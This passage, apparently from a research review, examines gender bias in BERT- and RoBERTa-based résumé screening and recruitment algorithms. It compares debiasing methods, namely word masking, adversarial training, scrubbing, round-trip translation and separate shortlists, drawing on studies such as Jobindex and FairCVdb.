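The study mainly examines what happens when a company shortlists equal numbers of men and women and a manager then chooses from the list. In simulations of jobs where most applicants were men, women were on average 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlist, but 41% of those the manager passed to the next stage. In engineering and technical jobs, that last share was only 36%.

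This can happen even if the manager is not prejudiced. If women are a minority of the applicants, filling half the list with women means going further down the women's ranking than the men's. These extra women tend to lose out at the next stage if the manager's criteria match the algorithm's, whereas the women on the list do as well as the men if the criteria are unrelated. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated an average correlation of 0.43 between the managers' scores and the algorithm's. A screening model that closely imitates the managers therefore makes a balanced shortlist less effective.

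### A Danish recruitment platform

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a system in daily use. It studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown the recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can consult or skip to search for themselves. Of the two authors, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data.

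The algorithm is a cross-encoder. Unlike Randstad's model, it processes a job advertisement and a CV together to predict how well they match. Kaya and Bogers had described the approach in *An Exploration of Sentence-Pair Classification for Algorithmic Recruiting* (2023). They adapted BERT's pre-training task of predicting whether one passage follows another, fine-tuning the model on past matches and mismatches to predict whether a CV fits a job.

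The 2026 study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates for these jobs, counting repeated contacts. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names for people who had not stated it. The trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender.

For each month, the researchers took everyone with a CV online and divided the share of women who were selected by the share of men who were selected. This is the selection-rate ratio, except that it exceeds 1 when women are selected at a higher rate. To compare the algorithm with Jobindex's recruiters, they counted the algorithm's top-ranked candidates for each job as selected, taking as many as the recruiters had actually contacted.

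| How the candidates were chosen | Jobs | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| By recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| By recruiters who consulted the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – candidates taken from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – candidates found in later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |

In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, a ratio of 0.699 would mean selecting 41 women for every 59 men. The algorithm on its own was clearly less favourable to women than the recruiters were. The recruiters also selected women less often than men, even though Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and genders from them.

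Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters decided for themselves when to consult the algorithm, so the two groups of jobs may differ. The published averages suggest that they do. On the jobs where recruiters consulted the list, the algorithm's own ratio was 0.710. For the overall average to be 0.699, its ratio on the skipped jobs must have been about 0.68. The recruiters therefore ended up about 0.14 above the algorithm when they consulted the list and about 0.13 above it when they skipped it. This is a rough calculation from monthly averages, but it suggests that most of the apparent benefit of combining the two could come from the choice of jobs. (The paper's text gives the difference between the two groups of recruiters as 0.063, but the averages imply 0.041.)

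The algorithm's low ratio doesn't prove that it treats equally suitable women unfairly, either, because the comparison group is everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suit the job. If Jobindex handled more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, even a fair algorithm would recommend more men.

Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within job categories for the people recruiters contacted, but not for the algorithm's lists. Women were over-represented in 13 of the 87 categories and men in nearly all the others. The ratio was 0.58 in construction and civil engineering, 1.39 in executive management, and 0.73 even in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's. The mix of vacancies therefore can't explain all of the gap in the recruiters' choices, though differences in skills within each category might explain some of it.

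Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned bias from the period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. This is possible, but according to the study, the algorithm learned from candidates' own positive or negative responses after a recruiter had contacted them. If recruiters had contacted women only when the match was exceptionally good, those women might have responded more positively than the men, and the algorithm would have learned to favour women. This resembles the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. The gap could also have arisen because women were less interested in the jobs they were offered, or because candidates whom recruiters had passed over were counted as mismatches in the training data. The study did not train a second model on different labels, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

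### How few studies there are

Only Kaya and Bogers appear to have published the gender gap of a BERT-style model on real candidates. Others, such as Lavi and colleagues in their work for Randstad, had suitable data but measured something else. No published study seems to have trained BERT or RoBERTa on an employer's real decisions and then checked the model's shortlist against independent, fair judgements of the same applicants.

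Several related studies fill in parts of the picture:

- **A commercial assessment platform.** Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of 60 models built for 26 employers. Across about 400,000 candidates, women's selection rate was 0.98 times men's. The platform had made fairness one of its aims in building the models, and the researchers are affiliated with it. Webster's description doesn't indicate that the models were text encoders.
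- **Chinese job boards.** *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and Kuhn, who found gender bias in the boards' recommendations. Algorithms that received gender as an input produced systematic gaps, which is a different problem from learning gender through proxies.
- **LinkedIn.** In a study with Ghose and Ipeirotis, Parasurama found that recruiters at IT firms were more likely to contact women than men on the site. The result reflects the recruiters' choices as well as LinkedIn's algorithm, so it can't show how either would behave alone.
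- **Simulated screening.** Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, used language models to retrieve résumés, which is closer to an encoder's task than answering a prompt is. Some systems discriminated significantly by gender and race, and Black men fared especially badly. The simulation did not train the models on an employer's past decisions.

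### Why results from chatbots don't carry over

Researchers have published far more about chatbots, which anyone can test with invented résumés. Many of these models slightly favour women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ten of the thirteen models favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.8 percentage points. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots 60 Japanese-style résumés under men's and women's names. On a ten-point scale, the women's versions scored an average of 0.16 points higher, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the five models. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Webster, however, found that the direction of bias varied with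 the model and the job.

These results are weak evidence about a classifier trained on an employer's own records. One proposed explanation for the chatbots' preference is alignment training, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to change how it responds. BERT and RoBERTa did not go through this training. A prompted chatbot also has no past decisions to match, whereas training penalises a classifier for departing from the assessors' marks. If those marks are ten points lower for women, a classifier that starts out favouring women by two points will make large errors, and training will push it towards the assessors' bias. Given enough examples, the same should happen to a chatbot that an employer fine-tunes on its own hiring decisions.

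## Removing gender information before or during training

If a scorer penalises women because it detects their gender in the text, hiding that information should close the gap even when the training scores stay biased. Researchers have tried removing gender words before the encoder reads the biography, and training the scoring head to ignore the gender information that the encoder passes on. Both methods are possible remedies, and they also test the explanation, because a gap with another cause would remain. Rebalancing the training data helped some occupation classifiers but could do little here, because FairCVdb already has equal numbers of men and women and the bias is in the scores.

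### Masking influential words

In their 2025 study, Peña and colleagues started from the scorers they had trained on biased scores. They used the mask token, the blank marker from pre-training, to replace candidates' names, explicit gender words and the suspicious words that integrated gradients had identified, such as "husband" and "children". Then they trained new heads on the same biased scores.

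The gender gap in selection rates almost disappeared. The selection-rate ratio rose from 0.441 to 0.969 for BERT and from 0.493 to 0.961 for RoBERTa. Men got 254 of the 500 places on the BERT-based shortlist and 245 on the RoBERTa-based one. The KL divergence fell from over 0.3 to 0.027 for BERT and 0.017 for RoBERTa. These values are not far above the 0.008 and 0.012 found after training on neutral scores.

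The new heads had the same training scores, encoders and competencies as the old ones. If the penalty had come through the competencies, it would have remained after the masking, so it must have come through the words that Peña and colleagues removed.

Masking also helped the scorers find good candidates. Overall recall was 75.4% for BERT and 73.0% for RoBERTa, about four and three points higher than before masking but still slightly lower than after training on neutral scores. One reason may be that the penalty remains in the training scores after gender is masked. If the head can't tell men's applications from women's, the penalty acts like random noise and makes the true pattern harder to learn. Masking may also have removed useful words, such as "engineering" and "psychology", that help to identify a candidate's sector.

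The mask token could itself leak gender, because BERT's vector for a masked pronoun may encode whether the missing word is more likely to be "she" or "he". Deleting the pronoun instead of masking it would avoid this. The nearly equal shortlists suggest that any leak did little harm in this experiment.

*PBa-LLM*, a follow-up from the same group (Mancera, Morales and colleagues, 2025), used six programs to find and mask people's names or locations, and combined this with the group's earlier methods for reducing bias. It reports that men made up between 50.6% and 51.0% of the top 100 with either encoder. But many of the percentages, such as 50.75%, are impossible for a list of 100 people. The figures for the untreated scorers are also identical to those Peña and colleagues reported for a list of 500, and the figures for bias reduction without masking are identical to those they reported for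 training on neutral scores. The study therefore can't confirm the earlier result.

### How adversarial training works

Masking requires someone to decide which words to remove, whereas adversarial training leaves the text unchanged and uses two networks. One predicts the candidate's score, and the other predicts the candidate's gender from the first network's internal values. The first is trained to make that gender prediction fail. Peña and colleagues adapted this method from *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which used it to stop an image classifier from recognising handwritten digits by their colour.

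Let *r* be the 300 numbers that the first layer of the scoring head produces for a candidate, and let *Z* again be the candidate's gender. Peña and colleagues train the scorer to minimise

loss = score error + *λ* · *I*(*Z*; *r*)

The second term is the mutual information between gender and the representation, the amount by which knowing *r* reduces uncertainty about gender. With equal numbers of men and women, the uncertainty starts at one bit. If *r* makes every candidate's gender 99% certain, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. At 77% it is 0.22 bits, and if *r* reveals nothing it is zero. The weight *λ*, which Peña and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how strongly training favors hiding gender over scoring accurately.

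Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly, because that would require the true probability of each gender for every possible *r*. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate it with an auxiliary classifier. In the recruitment scorer, training goes like this:

1. The frozen encoder turns a batch of biographies into vectors, and the first layer of the head condenses each one into 300 numbers.
2. The rest of the head predicts the scores, and the software compares them with the biased training scores.
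3. The auxiliary classifier, a small network with 20 hidden units, reads the same 300 numbers and guesses each candidate's gender.
4. The software adjusts the auxiliary classifier to make its guesses better.
5. The software adjusts the first layer to make those guesses worse, and to make the predicted scores more accurate.
6. The cycle repeats with the next batch. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary classifier, so the finished scorer doesn't need to know anyone's gender.

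The fifth step uses gradient reversal. Training normally changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. A gradient reversal layer passes numbers forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back from the gender classifier. For a weight *θ* in the shared layers, the resulting gradient is

∂(score error)/∂*θ* − *λ* · ∂(gender error)/∂*θ*

and training moves the weight in the opposite direction to this number. Suppose that raising a weight would reduce both errors, with gradients of −0.3 for the score and −2 for gender. If *λ* is 0.1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the weight still rises, but more slowly. If *λ* is 0.2, the combined gradient is +0.1 and the weight falls. With biased training scores, this conflict is unavoidable, since gender helps to predict them.

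Making the gender classifier fail is not quite the same as hiding gender, as Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, point out. A classifier that is wrong about everybody has a very high error, but anyone could learn each candidate's gender by reversing its answers. Kim and colleagues deal with this by adding a term that rewards uncertainty:

Σ *Q*(*Z* | *r*) log *Q*(*Z* | *r*)

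Here *Q* is the probability that the classifier gives to each gender, and the sum runs over both. The term is −0.69 when the classifier gives each gender 50% and about −0.06 when it gives one gender 99%, whether or not that prediction is correct. Minimising the term therefore pushes the classifier towards an even split rather than towards confident mistakes.

### Results in the Madrid study

Adversarial training reduced the gap less than masking did. The selection-rate ratio was 0.845 for BERT and 0.831 for RoBERTa, so both scorers passed the four-fifths threshold. Men got 271 of the 500 places with BERT and 273 with RoBERTa. A random draw would be at least as uneven as the BERT result about 5% of the time and the RoBERTa result about 3% of the time, so some bias probably remained. The women on the BERT-based shortlist were also still slightly better qualified than the men, since 87% of the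 women and 80% of the men belonged in the true top 500.

When Peña and colleagues plotted the 300 numbers on a map, candidates grouped by sector again, as they did after training on neutral scores. But men and women still formed separate groups within each sector, so the numbers still contained information about gender, even though the head had learned to rely on it less.

Surprisingly, adversarial training gave the best overall recall, at 83.0% for BERT and 80.0% for RoBERTa. Peña and colleagues suggest that hiding gender made the scorers rely more on the other features. This can't fully explain the result, because gender was of no use to the scorers trained on neutral scores, yet the BERT-based one reached only 78.2%. The extra task may have kept the head from fitting accidental patterns in the training data, or the gain may be due to chance. The experiment would need to be repeated with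 several random seeds before an employer could count on a gain in accuracy.

### Scrubbing and adversarial training compared

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested whether adversarial training could replace scrubbing. They used the scrubbed biographies that come with FairCVdb, which leave out only names, pronouns and titles. In a lawyer's biography that Peña and colleagues printed as an example in 2023, scrubbing deletes "she" and "Ms" but leaves mentions of early childhood special education and family law, which may still suggest a woman.

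The scorers trained on biased scores and original biographies had ratios of 0.266 for BERT and 0.299 for RoBERTa. The true top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women. The table shows the results of each treatment.

| Treatment | Encoder | Women in top 100 | Selection-rate ratio | Best men found | Best women found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | BERT | 26 | 0.351 | 46 | 25 | 0.131 |
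| Adversarial training only | RoBERTa | 40 | 0.667 | 44 | 35 | 0.034 |
| Scrubbing only | BERT | 42 | 0.724 | 40 | 34 | 0.023 |
| Scrubbing only | RoBERTa | 42 | 0.724 | 39 | 34 | 0.023 |
| Both | BERT | 43 | 0.754 | 45 | 35 | 0.021 |
| Both | RoBERTa | 39 | 0.639 | 43 | 32 | 0.021 |

Every ratio is below four-fifths, but the last four rows are too similar to rank. Adding adversarial training to scrubbing gave women one more place with BERT and three fewer with RoBERTa. The published fall in women's recall with RoBERTa, from 66.7% to 62.7%, is a difference of two women. Even the split of 58 men and 42 women after scrubbing could be due to chance, since a random draw would be at least that uneven about 13% of the time.

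Across all nine encoders in the study, the top 100 contained on average 22 women without treatment, 35 after adversarial training, 43 after scrubbing and 43 after both, assuming that men held the majority on every list. On the original text, adversarial training improved the ratio, the KL divergence and the recall gap for every encoder. On scrubbed text, it raised the ratio for five encoders, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements scrubbing but can't replace it. The claim that it can't replace scrubbing is well supported. The claim that it complements scrubbing is weaker, because adding it to scrubbing left the average number of women unchanged, although it did help most of the scorers find slightly more of the best candidates.

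### Why the two studies disagree

The Madrid study suggests that removing words solves the problem and that adversarial training mostly solves it. In the Brussels study, neither method brought BERT or RoBERTa up to the four-fifths threshold. Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the shortlists, which had 500 names in Madrid and 100 in Brussels. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, Madrid's adversarial scorers would have had ratios of about 0.79 and 0.77 on a list of 100, just below the threshold. The ratios for the Brussels scorers trained on scrubbed text would have risen to about 0.79 on a list of 500.

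The same assumption allows all the results to be put on one scale. The table shows how many standard deviations men's average score must have been above women's to produce each shortlist. A negative number means women's average was higher.

| Treatment | Madrid, BERT | Madrid, RoBERTa | Brussels, BERT | Brussels, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Removing words | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
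| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Both | – | – | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Chance can move these figures by roughly 0.1 either way for the Madrid lists and 0.2 for the shorter Brussels ones, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.13 could easily be chance. The two studies therefore agree more than their ratios suggest. In both, removing words eliminated most of the gap. Their KL divergences, which don't depend on list length, are also close, at 0.027 and 0.017 in Madrid and 0.023 for both encoders in Brussels.

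If Madrid's masking did work better, there are two likely reasons. First, Peña and colleagues masked words such as "husband" and "children", which the scrubbed biographies used in Brussels still contained. A probe could still identify gender from those biographies about 77% of the time. Second, the Brussels scorers trained on absolute error and the Madrid ones on squared error. In the idealised case worked out earlier, at 77% predictability, 54% of a penalty survives under absolute error but only 29% under squared error. The gap that remained in Brussels was about a quarter of the original, which is closer to 29%, but the margin of error includes both no gap and about half the original gap.

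The results clearly differ only for adversarial training with BERT, where the gap was 0.10 in Madrid and 0.43 in Brussels. This is most likely because of how Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys chose their models. They tuned *λ* and the other settings separately for each encoder, and rejected any model whose error against the biased scores was more than 30% above that of a model chosen for accuracy alone. This rule can exclude the fairest models. If the penalty is 0.1, as the dataset's error figures suggest, a scorer that ignores gender has an average error of at least 0.05, because it gives the same score to men and women whose labels differ by 0.1. The rule allows such an error only if the most accurate model has an error of at least 0.038.

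The BERT-based scorer that the researchers selected had an error of 0.034, which it could hardly have achieved without using gender. The RoBERTa-based one had an error of 0.047 and a much smaller gap. Across all nine encoders, the more closely an adversarially trained scorer matched the biased scores, the more its scores for men and women differed (the correlation between error and KL divergence was −0.98). The contrast between 0.351 for BERT and 0.667 for RoBERTa is therefore probably due more to which models the selection procedure picked than to the encoders.

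Both studies also relied on single training runs, which makes their results less certain. Adversarial training is especially likely to vary between runs because two networks change in response to each other, so a different seed might have changed how the methods ranked.

### Round-trip translation

Deleting gender words leaves an applicant's writing style intact, and style may also reveal gender. Petkova and colleagues tried to remove these stylistic cues by using Google Translate to translate scrubbed biographies into French and back into English. This is meant to keep the meaning but lose some of the author's habits of expression. When scrubbing, they replaced some gendered words instead of deleting them, changing "fireman" to "firefighter" and "mother" to "parent" to preserve the information.

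They then trained a BERT-based scorer on the biased scores. Its top 100 included 44 women, compared with 23 for a scorer trained on the original biographies, and its top ten included five, up from one. The KL divergence fell from 0.237 to 0.015.

Petkova and colleagues didn't test scrubbing and translation separately, so translation may have contributed nothing. In the later Brussels study, scrubbing alone put 42 women in BERT's top 100. The difference of two women between the studies could easily be due to chance, and the two scorers had different designs.

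Translating a text into another language and back can also reintroduce gender information. The French phrase "sa carrière" can mean "his career" or "her career", so the software may have to choose a pronoun when translating back into English, and it may choose according to stereotype. An employer who uses this method should remove gender information again afterwards.

Treatment raised women's scores but lowered men's, a side effect that other ways of hiding gender should share. The average difference between the predictions and the neutral scores barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.049, as the theory predicts if the penalty is 0.1. Before treatment, women's scores were about 0.1 too low and men's were roughly right. Afterwards, the scorer couldn't distinguish men from women, so everyone's score was about 0.05 too low. This doesn't matter if the employer interviews the top 100, but an employer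 with a fixed pass mark would reject some men who used to pass unless it lowered the mark.

### Other ways to hide gender

Tang and colleagues provide a rare comparison with repeated runs, although their BERT-based classifiers predicted occupations from biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained the classifiers three times with each method and measured the difference between the rates at which the classifiers assigned occupations to men and to women. The difference was 2.0 points with ordinary training and 2.1 with adversarial training, so adversarial training did not measurably reduce it.

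Two other methods did slightly better. Iterative nullspace projection trains a simple probe to find the direction in the representation that best separates men from women, removes that direction, and repeats with a new probe. It reduced the difference to 1.7 points. The researchers' own method, which adds random noise to the part of the representation that carries gender, reduced it to 1.6 points.

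None of these figures is likely to reach zero, because men and women in the dataset have different occupations and even a flawless classifier would assign those occupations to them at different rates. The labels also contain no deliberate penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods prevent a scorer from copying one. It does suggest that the success of adversarial training on FairCVdb may not carry over to other tasks.

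Removing a gender direction from word vectors beforehand, without using the hiring data, seems to achieve very little. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted names, gender words and hobbies from real résumés, then tried such vectors. Using the vectors lowered a classifier's AUROC for predicting gender only from 0.68 to 0.67.

There is no comparable test of masking or adversarial training on a fully fine-tuned encoder with deliberately biased scores. Masking should carry over more easily, because removing a word from the text removes it for any encoder. But a fine-tuned encoder might pick up subtler clues to gender that a frozen one does not. Adversarial training would be harder but potentially more effective, since it could change the encoder itself and not just the head.

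### Losing relevant experience

A common objection to all these methods is that they can remove information about qualifications along with gender. In the résumés Parasurama and Sedoc studied, the word "forklift" was associated with men, but a warehouse manager needs to know who can drive one, and deleting the word would hurt every applicant who can. Their callback model became useless once they had removed enough words to hide gender almost completely.

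Zhou and colleagues define a representation as sufficient if it keeps everything in the application that helps to predict the target, and as fair if it is independent of gender. A representation can be both when the target itself is independent of gender. When it isn't, some of the information that helps to predict the target also reveals gender, and the developer has to choose how much of it to keep.

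When hiring scores are biased, the overlap contains both the assessors' penalty, which the employer should want to remove, and real experience that men and women have in different amounts. Losing either can lower accuracy against the old scores, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the method has discarded anything valuable.

Results on FairCVdb can't show how serious the objection is, because a scorer needs the biographies only to identify the candidate's sector and so loses little when words are removed. Recall after masking and scrubbing would therefore probably be lower on real applications than the good FairCVdb figures suggest.

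Developers can preserve more useful information by replacing gendered job titles instead of deleting them, and by protecting chosen information from the adversary. Peña and colleagues attached their gender classifier to a layer that processes only the biography and added the competencies later, so adversarial training couldn't suppress a candidate's education or years of experience. The Brussels scorers combined the biography and competencies first, which exposes both to the adversary. Exposing the competencies made little difference on FairCVdb, where they are unrelated to gender, but it could matter a lot for an employer whose female applicants have had less time in paid work. However, if a protected competency reveals gender, the scorer could still use it to penalize candidates for their gender.

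### Constraining the shortlist instead

Some researchers argue that employers should correct the outcome instead, because hiding gender completely has such large drawbacks. Parasurama and Sedoc recommend considering fairness constraints that explicitly use gender, and cite LinkedIn's recruiter search, which ensures a certain gender distribution in its results. The simplest way to do this is to rank men and women separately and take the top candidates from each list.

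This works very well against a uniform penalty, which leaves the best women at the top of the women's list. The employer doesn't need to find proxies for gender or delete any words.

Ranking men and women on separate lists works less well if the penalty varies among women. If assessors marked down only mothers, separate lists would give women as a group their share of places, but childless women would take places from better-qualified mothers. The employer also has to decide what share of places women should get, which is difficult when nobody knows how many of the best candidates are women. A balanced shortlist also may not lead to balanced hiring, as the simulations with real technology companies showed.

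Parasurama and Sedoc reply that the two approaches are "not mutually exclusive", and that an employer may want both a model that ignores gender cues and a constraint on its results. That is true, but the two can interfere with each other. In the idealised case with a ten-point penalty, squared error and text that reveals gender 77% of the time, women whose applications look typical of women lose 7.7 points and other women lose 2.3. Partial scrubbing reduces the gap between men and women, but it also changes the order of the women, and using separate lists can't correct that. With the original text, almost all women would have lost nearly the same amount. An employer who plans to use separate lists might therefore get a better ranking without scrubbing.

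Separate lists may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment-related tests. With a constraint during training, the finished classifier makes decisions without receiving applicants' gender. Tang and colleagues include such a constraint in their method by adding the absolute difference between the average predictions for men and for women to the training loss. But this term pushes the averages together whether the difference comes from prejudice or from qualifications, so it depends on the same judgement about how many women ought to succeed.
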